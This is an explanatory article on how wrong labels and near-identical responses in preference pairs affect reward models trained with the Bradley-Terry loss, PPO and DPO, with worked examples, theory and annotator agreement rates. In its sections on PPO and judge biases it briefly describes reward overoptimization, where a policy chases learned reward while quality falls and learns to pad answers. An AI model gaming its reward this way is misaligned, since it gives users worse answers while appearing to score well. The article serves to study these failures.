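# How label noise and similar responses in preference data affect reward models

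## Preference pairs, reward models and the two defects

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The reward model learns from these choices, which are recorded as preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

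A preference pair can be defective in two ways. The label may mark the wrong response as better, which is label noise, or the two responses may be so similar that even a correct label carries little information. These defects are distinct, but they often occur together because people mislabel pairs more often when the responses are hard to tell apart.

### From a label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, training a reward model on preference pairs, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model that produces the responses is called the policy.

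The policy writes two responses to the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Response A gives ten minutes and advises cooling the egg in cold water. Response B gives four minutes and adds that eggs contain protein. An annotator, either a person or another language model, picks A.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-trained language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single score. To connect scores with labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a reward r and sets the probability that A wins to

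$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.8 gives 69%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then minimizes the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin.

Suppose the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. If the annotator chose A, the margin is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B by mistake, the margin is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score in proportion to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the wrong one. So on this pair, which the model already orders correctly, a wrong label has more than twice the effect of a correct one.

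The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the egg label equally well. A raw score therefore means little. Researchers more often report pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the labelled winner scores higher. Guessing gets 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it can stay high while label noise shrinks the margins.

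The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in reward matters, and pairs are independent of one another, with no effects of individual annotators. Real preferences often violate these assumptions, but when data do follow the model, fitting it by maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews the long statistical literature behind this result.

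### What developers do with the preferences

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates N answers to the egg question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in small, limited steps. A penalty holds the policy near a frozen copy of itself from before this stage, the reference policy. PPO is then maximizing the average of

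$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and β sets the price of drifting away. The bracket is the log ratio of the two probabilities, and its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The penalty matters because the reward model has only seen labels for a certain range of responses. Outside that range its scores are guesswork, and a policy that chases them can end in overoptimization: the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

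Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The penalized objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives β times the log ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses share it. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and the result is a loss on the policy itself:

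$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, A, by 3 and lowered that of the rejected response, B, by 5. The implied margin is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, as before. Lowering A's log-probability by 2 and B's by 10 would give the same loss, but would leave the policy less likely to generate A than before training.

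### Kinds of wrong label

A label is only wrong relative to some reference, which can be an expert, a majority of annotators or a gold reward model. Many experiments use a gold reward model, usually a larger one that stands in for true preferences. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model for a 770-million-parameter policy and counted a label as noisy if it contradicted the gold model's ordering.

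The measured noise rate depends a good deal on the reference labels, so two papers that both report "20% noise" can have quite different datasets. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels disagreed with their noiseless counterparts without any deliberate corruption, because the labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, under which the worse response sometimes wins. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also draws its simulated labels from the Bradley-Terry model, but its flip rate counts only the labels that the experimenters reversed afterwards. If the better response wins 80% of the time before any labels are reversed, reversing a random 20% of them leaves 32% disagreeing with the true order.

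The easiest noise to simulate is a uniform random flip. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) swaps the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability p, whatever the pair contains. This represents misclicks or a data pipeline bug fairly well but human judgment poorly, because it flips the label as often when a careful answer is paired with gibberish as when it is paired with another careful answer.

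A more realistic scheme lets the error rate grow as the quality gap shrinks. Gao and colleagues do this by dividing the gold reward gap by a temperature before applying the logistic function. At temperature 1, a gap of 3 produces a wrong label about 5% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 about 45% of the time. Raising the temperature makes the label for every pair noisier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that the simulated annotator labels correctly 90% of the time at temperature 1 but only 75% of the time at temperature 2.

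This is the most common example of instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error varies from pair to pair, but there are others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models labelling in two stages. The annotator first forms a Bradley-Terry preference, and then distraction or malicious editing reverses it with a probability that depends on the content and on how the two responses relate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* includes a design called "clear-cut flips", which, judging by the name, puts the errors on comparisons with an obvious winner. This is the opposite of the usual assumption, and each flipped label would probably do more damage.

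Much preference data now comes from AI judges. Gao and colleagues model such a judge as adding a normally distributed error to each response's gold reward and preferring the response with the higher total. Wrong labels are again most common on close pairs. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, about 44% of labels are wrong when the gold rewards differ by 0.2, and about 2% when they differ by 3. This pattern is hard to tell apart from the temperature scheme's, but the two differ when the same pair is labelled again. A distracted annotator may get it right the next time, so repeated votes help, whereas a fixed judge model will tend to repeat its mistake.

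Real judges have systematic biases, which the Gaussian scheme still leaves out because its errors favor no particular kind of response. Zhao gives the example of length. Annotators prefer detailed answers because terse ones omit important qualifications, so the reward model learns to use length as a predictor and the policy learns to pad its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to labelers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A well-known prompt for AI judges that Lambert reproduces tells the model to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, which suggests that its designers worried about these biases. Collecting more labels from the same source does not remove a bias of this kind, and the reward model only learns it more precisely.

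Finally, people disagree without anyone being wrong. One reader of the egg answers may want the tip about cold water, while another wants only the number. If the majority sets the reference, the minority's labels count as noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split between two camps with firm opinions produces the same small reward gap as a population that finds A very slightly better but wavers. Zhao warns that averaging such labels can erase the structure that most needs preserving.

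### Measuring how alike two responses are

Researchers measure response similarity in several ways, and the measures don't agree.

Embedding cosine similarity roughly measures how close two responses are in meaning. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Shen and colleagues use a small public embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and call pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information". These vectors mostly reflect topic and phrasing, so two egg answers that differ only in the number of minutes would probably have a similarity close to 1.

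Edit distance compares the spelling of two texts by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The normalized version divides this count by length. "27 + 48 = 75" and "27 + 48 = 76" differ in one of twelve characters, so their normalized distance is 0.08. Turning "No" into "Never" takes four edits, which divided by five letters gives 0.8, although the two mean nearly the same thing as answers to a yes-or-no question.

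Another approach measures similarity by the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy gives the two responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) starts from the observation that a model tends to give similar probabilities to a chosen and a rejected response with similar meanings. But two unrelated answers can also happen to be equally probable, so a small difference is only weak evidence that the responses are similar.

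Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, propose a measure built from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes at each position in the text. Add up these vectors over the chosen response to get a, and over the rejected response to get b. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - a \cdot a$$

and a higher score stands for a more similar pair. Unlike cosine similarity or edit distance, the score depends on which response carries the "chosen" label, because swapping the two replaces a · a with b · b. A flipped label can therefore change how similar a pair looks by this measure.

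### Similar wording and similar quality

None of these measures tracks quality. Two responses can be close in wording and far apart in merit, or the other way round.

| | Close in quality | Far apart in quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Close in wording** | Two refusals that differ in one polite phrase. The label is near a coin toss and there is little to learn. | Two sums that differ in one digit, one of them wrong. The label is easy to check, and the lesson sits in a single character. |
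| **Far apart in wording** | Two different essays of equal merit. The label reflects taste or chance, and the model may learn some incidental feature of the winner. | A correct explanation and an off-topic ramble. The label is reliable, but many features could account for it. |

The label's reliability depends mostly on the quality gap (the columns). Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less as the responses came closer in quality. What the reward model can learn from the label depends on how similar the responses are (the rows), because whatever they share largely cancels out of the margin. A filter that drops pairs with high cosine similarity removes the top row, which includes both the refusals and the sums. A filter that drops pairs with a small quality gap removes the left column but keeps the sums. Papers describe both filters as removing "similar" or "ambiguous"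 pairs, which makes their results easy to misread.

Similarity between the two responses in a pair is also different from near-duplication across a dataset. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The two responses in a pair could be very different, but the pairs overlapped heavily, and Lambert reports that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. Removing duplicates doesn't help when every prompt is unique but the two responses in each pair are nearly identical. Some repetition is useful, because when several people label the same pair, their disagreements give a direct estimate of how noisy the labels are.

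## What statistical theory predicts

### Random flips shrink the margin

Uniform random flips are the easiest kind of label noise to analyse. Let D be the true reward gap between two responses, so that under the Bradley-Terry model the better one wins with probability σ(D). A bug then swaps the labels of a random fraction ε of all pairs. The better response carries the "chosen" label if it won and the bug left the pair alone, or if it lost and the bug swapped the pair. Together these cases have probability

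$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(D) + \varepsilon\,\bigl(1-\sigma(D)\bigr) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(D)$$

With enough data, the ordinary loss pushes the reward model to match q, because nothing in the loss accounts for the bug. The ideal margin M is then the gap that would have produced q without any flips:

$$M = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If D is 2, the better response wins 88% of the time. With 10% of labels flipped, it is labeled "chosen" 80% of the time, and the ideal margin is 1.42. With 30% flipped, these figures fall to 65% and 0.63.

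Label noise preserves the order of the two responses as long as ε is below one half, because q − ½ equals (1 − 2ε)(σ(D) − ½), which then has the same sign as D. At one half the labels are coin tosses, and above it the model learns the reverse order. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which uses the same formula, adds that the flip rate can be estimated from labels only if it is below one half. A 30% flip rate with one set of rewards produces the same labels as a 70% flip rate with every reward's sign reversed, so estimating the rate requires assuming that most labels are right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a similar symmetry for annotators who each have their own reliability, and warns that policies trained on the two equivalent solutions would be optimized for opposite goals.

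Setting M to D/2 and solving for ε gives the flip rate that halves the ideal margin:

$$\varepsilon_{1/2} = \sigma(D/2)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(D/2)\bigr)$$

The flip rate needed to halve the margin has the form p(1 − p), which never exceeds ¼, so a rate of 25% is always enough. A lower rate is enough unless the gap is very small.

| True gap | Ideal margin, 10% flips | Ideal margin, 30% flips | Flip rate that halves the margin |
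|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 24.9% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 23.5% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 19.7% |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.84 | 4.5% |

Random flips shrink large gaps most because the margin cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). With 10% flips (ε = 0.1), the limit is 2.20, however much better one response is than another. The temperature scheme of Gao and colleagues instead multiplies every gap by the same factor. At temperature 2, gaps of 2 and 6 become 1 and 3, which keeps their ratio. With 10% flips they become 1.42 and 2.18, so the reward model mostly loses the distinction between better and far better. Experiments with deliberately flipped labels, covered later, measure this loss of margin directly.

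The ceiling also makes the labels inconsistent with any single set of scores. Suppose A's true score is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's. With 10% flips, the margin that best fits the labels is 1.42 for each of these pairs, which puts A 2.83 above C, but the margin that best fits the labels on A against C is only 2.05. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can't match all three margins. The margins in the table are therefore exact only for a model that could fit each pair separately.

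There is another way to see why margins shrink. The loss on a swapped label exceeds the loss on the correct one by exactly the margin m, because −ln σ(−m) = −ln σ(m) + m. Averaged over random flips, this gives

$$L_{\text{noisy}} = L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon \times (\text{mean margin on the clean labels})$$

Training on flipped labels therefore amounts to training on clean ones with a penalty on large margins. The same penalty can lead developers to choose the worse reward model when they compare losses on noisy held-out data. Suppose one model gets 95% of pairs right with a margin of 4 and the rest wrong by 1, while a weaker model gets 90% right with a margin of 1.5 and the rest wrong by 1.5. On clean labels the stronger model has the lower loss, 0.08 against 0.35. With 20% of labels flipped, it has the higher loss, 0.83 against 0.59. Pairwise accuracy still ranks the better model first,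 because measured accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε) times true accuracy. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) reports a similar difference in a related setting. In its simulations with 10% noise, AUC, the probability that a random positive item outranks a random negative one, always kept scoring functions in their true order, but the logistic loss sometimes did not.

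### What the flips cost in data

A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage by replacing σ(margin) with q in the loss, but this does not recover the lost information. For example, in a close pair with a gap of 0.2, the better response wins 55% of the time without flips and 52% with 30% flips. Its edge over chance falls from 5 percentage points to 2, while the random variation in the vote count stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect an edge grows with the inverse square of the edge, so 30% flips require about six times as many labels ((5/2)² = 6.25).

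When the reward gap D between two responses is small, randomly flipping a fraction ε of labels multiplies the information per pair by (1 − 2ε)². Matching the precision of clean labels then takes 1.6 times as much data with 10% flips, 2.8 times with 20%, and 25 times with 40%. Larger gaps increase the data needed further. The full factor is (1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)], where p = σ(D) is the probability of preferring the higher-reward response before flips and q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) is the probability after them. For a gap of 2 with 30% flips, this means 13.5 times as much data.

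All this assumes that flips are independent of one another and of the pair's content. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which draws its noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, reaches a similar conclusion. It proves the same square-root-logarithmic scaling law for noisy labels as for clean ones, but the law requires more comparisons to hold when labels are noisy. In the paper's experiments, the runs with noisy labels followed the predicted trend slightly less closely than the clean runs did.

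### When errors change the order

Real errors cluster on particular kinds of pair, and then a flip rate below one half no longer guarantees the right order.

Suppose the egg question has three answers: a detailed one with a true reward of 2, a short one with 1.5, and a poor one with 0. Annotators compare each of the good answers with the poor one. They skim long texts, so they mislabel 30% of the pairs that contain the detailed answer, but they make no extra mistakes on the short one. The reward model learns a margin over the poor answer of 0.63 for the detailed answer and 1.5 for the short one. It therefore ranks the short answer above the detailed one by 0.87, even though the detailed one is better by 0.5 and most labels on each kind of pair were right.

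Direct comparisons between the two good answers would not necessarily help. Suppose annotators label 100 comparisons of each possible pair and mislabel 30% of those that include the detailed answer. The detailed answer then wins about 120 of its 200 comparisons, and the short one wins about 127 of its 200. When all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so the short answer still ranks first.

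In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove general results about such noise for items with yes-or-no labels. Preference pairs fit this setting if the label records whether the first response won. If the error rate depends on the item but is always below one half, the label that is more likely without noise is also more likely with it. A sufficiently flexible model that learns to predict the noisy labels optimally will then also pick the right winner of each pair. The guarantee weakens as the highest error rate, ε_max, rises, because the bound on clean-label error is the excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ε_max. The bound is therefore 2.5 times the excess error if ε_max is 30% and 10 times if it is 45%.

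The guarantee covers only the 50% threshold. Menon and colleagues show that every other threshold shifts by an amount that depends on the pair's error rate. A pair with a true 80–20 split and 40% errors looks like 56–44, while a pair with a 70–30 split and 5% errors looks like 68–32, so the pair with the weaker true preference appears to have the stronger one. A reward model has to use these preference strengths because it ranks two responses that nobody compared by how strongly people preferred each one to a third, as with the egg answers.

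Menon and colleagues prove that under one realistic pattern of label errors, the noisy probabilities keep the same order as the true ones. In this pattern, the error rate is highest for items near 50–50 and falls as the correct label becomes more obvious. The result also requires a technical condition, which holds whenever both labels are equally prone to error. Annotators who struggle only with close calls fit this pattern, but annotators or AI judges who favor long or confident responses don't, because their errors depend on something other than the difference in quality.

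These results assume a rich class of models and unlimited data. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's 2008 proof that a linear model trained with a convex loss can end up close to random guessing even when every label is equally likely to be flipped. A deep reward model is far more flexible than a linear one, but that flexibility also lets it memorize wrong labels in a finite dataset, which the theory doesn't account for.

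### How much one pair can teach

Even a perfectly reliable label provides little information if the two responses barely differ. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) quantifies this with Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one can learn about an unknown parameter from an observation. With plenty of data, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total information.

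Assume that the reward is a known feature of the response times an unknown weight w. The two responses differ by x on this feature, so the first wins with probability p = σ(wx). Write y = 1 if it wins and y = 0 if it loses. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is x(y − p). Squaring this and averaging over the two outcomes gives the information in one pair:

$$I = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor x² is larger for pairs that differ more, and p(1 − p) is larger for pairs whose outcome is more uncertain. With a weight of 1, the feature difference equals the reward gap, so a larger gap increases x² but decreases p(1 − p).

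| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information in one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.021 |

Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, and it takes around 176 pairs with a gap of 0.1 to match one pair at the peak. A pair with a gap of zero gives no information, because the outcome is 50–50 whatever the weight is. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) makes the same point about comparing two identical alternatives. When the gap is very large, the outcome is almost certain. Shen, Sun and Ton compare this to matching a world chess champion against a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

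The figure of 2.4 assumes a single feature with a weight of 1. Real reward models have thousands of features, so two responses can differ greatly and still be equally good. Two very different essays of equal merit have p = ½ and a large feature difference. By this measure the pair is highly informative, because a model can learn from it which strengths offset which weaknesses. Although responses with nearly the same features are almost worthless for training, responses of similar quality can be among the best pairs available, provided that the labels are actually drawn from the Bradley-Terry model.

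Extra flips reduce the information in obvious pairs most. If the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it, a 10% rate reduces the information in a near-tie by a factor of 1.6 and in a pair with a gap of 5 by a factor of 22. This happens because a surprising result on an obvious pair would normally be strong evidence about the weight, but when flips are common it is probably a flip. The most informative gap in the one-feature case drops from 2.4 to about 1.8.

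The same algebra limits the harm a wrong label can do on a near-identical pair. A training step moves the weight by an amount proportional to (1 − σ(margin)) · x, where x is the feature difference between the two responses, so if x is tiny, the step is tiny whether or not the label is correct. This protection probably holds only partly for a full network, because it can change its features during training and learn to amplify an incidental difference between the responses.

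Shen, Sun and Ton apply the formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, treating its input features as fixed. They also have to use the current model's estimate of p, which may be poor early in training.

### Why similar responses get noisy labels

So far similarity and noise have been separate problems. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, make an assumption that ties them together. They represent each response as a vector and assume that every annotator's reward function is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the reward gap is at most a constant K times the distance between the two vectors:

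$$|r(x_1) - r(x_2)| \le K\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

If K is 2 and two responses are 0.1 apart, their rewards differ by at most 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, at least 45% of the labels on such a pair will on average disagree with the true order, even without misclicks or bugs. By the information formula, a pair with a fifth of another pair's feature difference also carries only about a twenty-fifth of the information per label when both pairs are close. Flipping 30% of the labels divides that by another 6.25, so it takes about 156 such labels to replace one clean label on the pair with the larger difference.

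The inequality requires similar responses to have similar rewards, but it also allows dissimilar responses to have equal rewards. Its usefulness depends on the distance measure. An embedding model may place a correct sum very close to one with a wrong digit, even though their rewards are very different. The assumption can then hold only if K is enormous, which makes the bound too loose to rule anything out. The link between similarity and noise is therefore much weaker for arithmetic, code and factual questions than for matters of style.

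### Near-duplicates across a dataset

Procaccia and colleagues also use the assumption to study near-copies of one response that appear in many pairs. Adding a near-copy, which they call an approximate clone, should not change the learned rewards, because it adds almost no information about what people want. They prove that the standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large rewards, does not meet this requirement.

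The counterexample has three responses and three groups of annotators, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and rank the responses in different orders. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. This is a cycle, so no single set of scores can represent it. The standard fit ranks the responses by average win rate, which puts A first with 53%, ahead of B with 50% and C with 47% (counting each response as winning 50% of the time against itself). If an exact copy of C is added and the annotators' preferences stay the same, B's 64% win rate against C and A's 45% win rate against C each count twice. B's average rises to 53.5% and A's falls to 51%, so B takes first place.

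Adding a copy of C can change the ranking only when annotators disagree, because a single shared Bradley-Terry reward would make the win rates consistent. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that when annotators' rewards differ, no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, B might beat A two thirds of the time because everyone mildly prefers B. The same win rate can arise when half the population strongly prefers B and the other half slightly prefers A, but the average difference in reward is then much larger.

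Their remedy for clones is a weighted likelihood. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The loss on each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses. In their illustration, the space is a unit square, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of one of the responses weighted 0.375 changes the weights of the other two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and its original share the remaining 0.42.

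In the proof, the original and its clone share roughly the weight that the original had alone. Because rewards are continuous, the clone wins and loses against the other responses at nearly the same rates as the original. The weighted loss therefore hardly changes. The penalty on large rewards makes the loss strongly convex, so it rises steeply enough around its single minimum that a small change in the loss moves the minimum only a little.

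The theorem assumes that the dataset contains every pair of responses, with win rates equal to those of the population. Preference datasets don't meet this assumption, since most responses appear in a single comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar responses first, and they also test the method with one comparison per response. In this test, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest after clones were added. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how often clones cause problems in practice.

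### The objection from irrelevant alternatives

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) object to the choice model itself in *RLHF and IIA*. When annotators pick the best of several responses, the natural extension of Bradley-Terry gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available.

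Near-synonyms break this rule. Suppose half of a population likes dogs and half likes cats, and a language model has to guess someone's favorite pet. People choosing between "dog" and "cat" split evenly. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", so it keeps its 50%, while the cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline", which get about 25% each. A model with IIA that gives all three words equal rewards predicts a third each.

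The mismatch can reverse the ranking a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of answer and 40% prefer another, and each query shows two answers of the popular type and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between the two similar answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the votes. A reward model fitted to these shares gives the less popular type the higher reward, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. With only one answer of each type, the split is 60–40, and the popular type correctly gets the higher reward, by 0.41.

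Xu and colleagues derive the general condition for this failure. For queries with three responses, it occurs when the majority's share is below (1 + z)/3, where z is the fraction of the policy's responses that belong to the majority's preferred type. If the policy produces that type 90% of the time, the reward model gets the order wrong whenever the majority is smaller than about 63%. A better policy therefore makes the failure more likely. For queries with two responses, the general condition gives a threshold of one half, so the majority always wins.

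They also tested this on a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. The only prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave terse answers and GPT-4 more informative ones, and simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferred response in around 70% of test cases when trained on 800 pairs, but in less than 50% when trained on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers each.

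For ordinary pairwise reward models and DPO, then, the objection mostly matters if the data format changes. It doesn't contradict the clone result, which does apply to pairs, because Xu and colleagues consider only two types of people and two types of answer, so a cycle like the one between A, B and C can't occur. Vote-splitting could still affect some pairwise datasets, such as those where annotators pick the best of three responses and the developer pairs the winner with each loser. In the 60–40 example, the unpopular answer would then beat each popular one in 40% of queries and lose to it in only 30%. Full rankings avoid this problem because the majority places both of its favorites above the other answer.

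Similar responses can bias some methods that treat a response's log-probability as its reward, even when the data consists of pairs. Xu and colleagues show that inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, two alternatives to DPO, favor whichever type of answer has more equivalent wordings. In their example of inclusive learning, the majority's preferred type has 10 wordings. The trained policy produces that type 60% of the time if the other type also has 10 wordings, but 13% of the time if the other type has 100. Long answers have more equivalent wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favor longer answers.

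### Guarantees for deep networks

Most of the results above assume fixed features or unlimited data. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions and bounds the regret, which is the average true reward lost by always choosing the response that the learned reward model scores highest.

Their bound depends on how often the best response wins clearly. The margin condition says that the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with a probability below ½ + t is at most a constant times

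$$t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

where α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α means fewer near-ties. At α = 0.5, halving t halves the permitted share of prompts, and at α = 0.8 it cuts that share to a sixteenth. Under this condition,

$$\text{regret} \le c\,\bigl(\text{squared error of the learned reward}\bigr)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

and without it the exponent is ⅓. If better training cuts the squared error by a factor of 1,000, the regret bound falls by a factor of 10 without the condition, by about 32 at α = 0.5, and by nearly 1,000 as α approaches 1. The reason is that when the best response leads by a wide margin, a somewhat inaccurate reward model still picks it.

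Luo and colleagues also bound how often the model picks the wrong response. This bound gives no guarantee as α approaches 0, but the regret bound still does. Picking the worse of two nearly equal responses counts as a full error in accuracy but barely lowers the reward. Pairwise accuracy on a dataset full of close pairs can therefore understate how well a reward model works in use.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and smooth, that the set of responses is finite, and that every pair of responses is compared often enough, directly or through other responses. It also assumes that the comparison model is correct, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the network's depth grows with the amount of data. Even under these assumptions, the bounds are very loose. For a reward function with 10 inputs and a smoothness of 2, halving the main term of the bound takes 2²¹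 (about two million) times as much data without the margin condition, and 2¹⁴ (16,384) times as much at α = 0.5. Language models have far more than 10 inputs. The theorem is useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but its bounds are little help in estimating how much preference data a developer needs.

In a simulation, Luo and colleagues trained small networks on 16,384 comparisons between two actions, with a reward that was a wavy function of 10 inputs. They replaced the true win probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the training pairs. As the share of these ambiguous pairs grew, regret on a clean test set became higher and more variable. This was true under both the Bradley-Terry model and a similar model based on the normal distribution, and for two other reward functions.

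The experiment confirms that random labels do harm. The paper also takes it as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs, but the simulation made labels ambiguous regardless of how far apart the two actions really were. If the affected pairs were a random sample, replacing a share m of the labels with near coin tosses has the same average effect as flipping labels uniformly at a rate of m/2, so the experiment covers flip rates from about 5% to 40%. It does not isolate pairs that are ambiguous because the two responses are about equally good, and the information formula suggests that some of those are worth keeping.

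## How noisy and how similar real preference data are

Researchers estimate how many labels in a preference dataset are wrong by measuring how often people agree, or by training a classifier to find labels that seem wrong. They can't count the errors directly because they don't know the right labels. These methods can give very different estimates for the same data.

### How often annotators agree

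The best-known agreement rates date from 2020 to 2022, when developers still relied mainly on human annotators. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers hired annotators to compare summaries of Reddit posts and labeled some of the same pairs themselves. On pairs from one small model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73%. The researchers excluded any comparison that either person called a tie, which probably raised both rates.

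Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries they compared came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model without this training and the other was written by a human. They agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed with each other. Some of the disagreement probably came from details that one person had missed, but people who discuss a case also tend to give way to each other.

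The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports similar agreement rates. The annotators who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously make people more consistent. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 training pairs that Anthropic published in 2022 and many experiments still use. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

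When two people agree on 73% of pairs, between 16% and 27% of the labels could be wrong, depending on how the mistakes are spread across pairs. If everyone makes independent mistakes at the same rate e on every pair, two people disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and 27% disagreement gives an e of 16%. The error rate is 27% if everyone labels the clear pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, because people then disagree on half of the guessed pairs and half of the guesses are wrong.

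| Agreement between two people | Error rate if mistakes are equally likely on every pair | Error rate if people guess on hard pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 13% | 23% |
| 73% | 16% | 27% |
| 63% | 25% | 37% |

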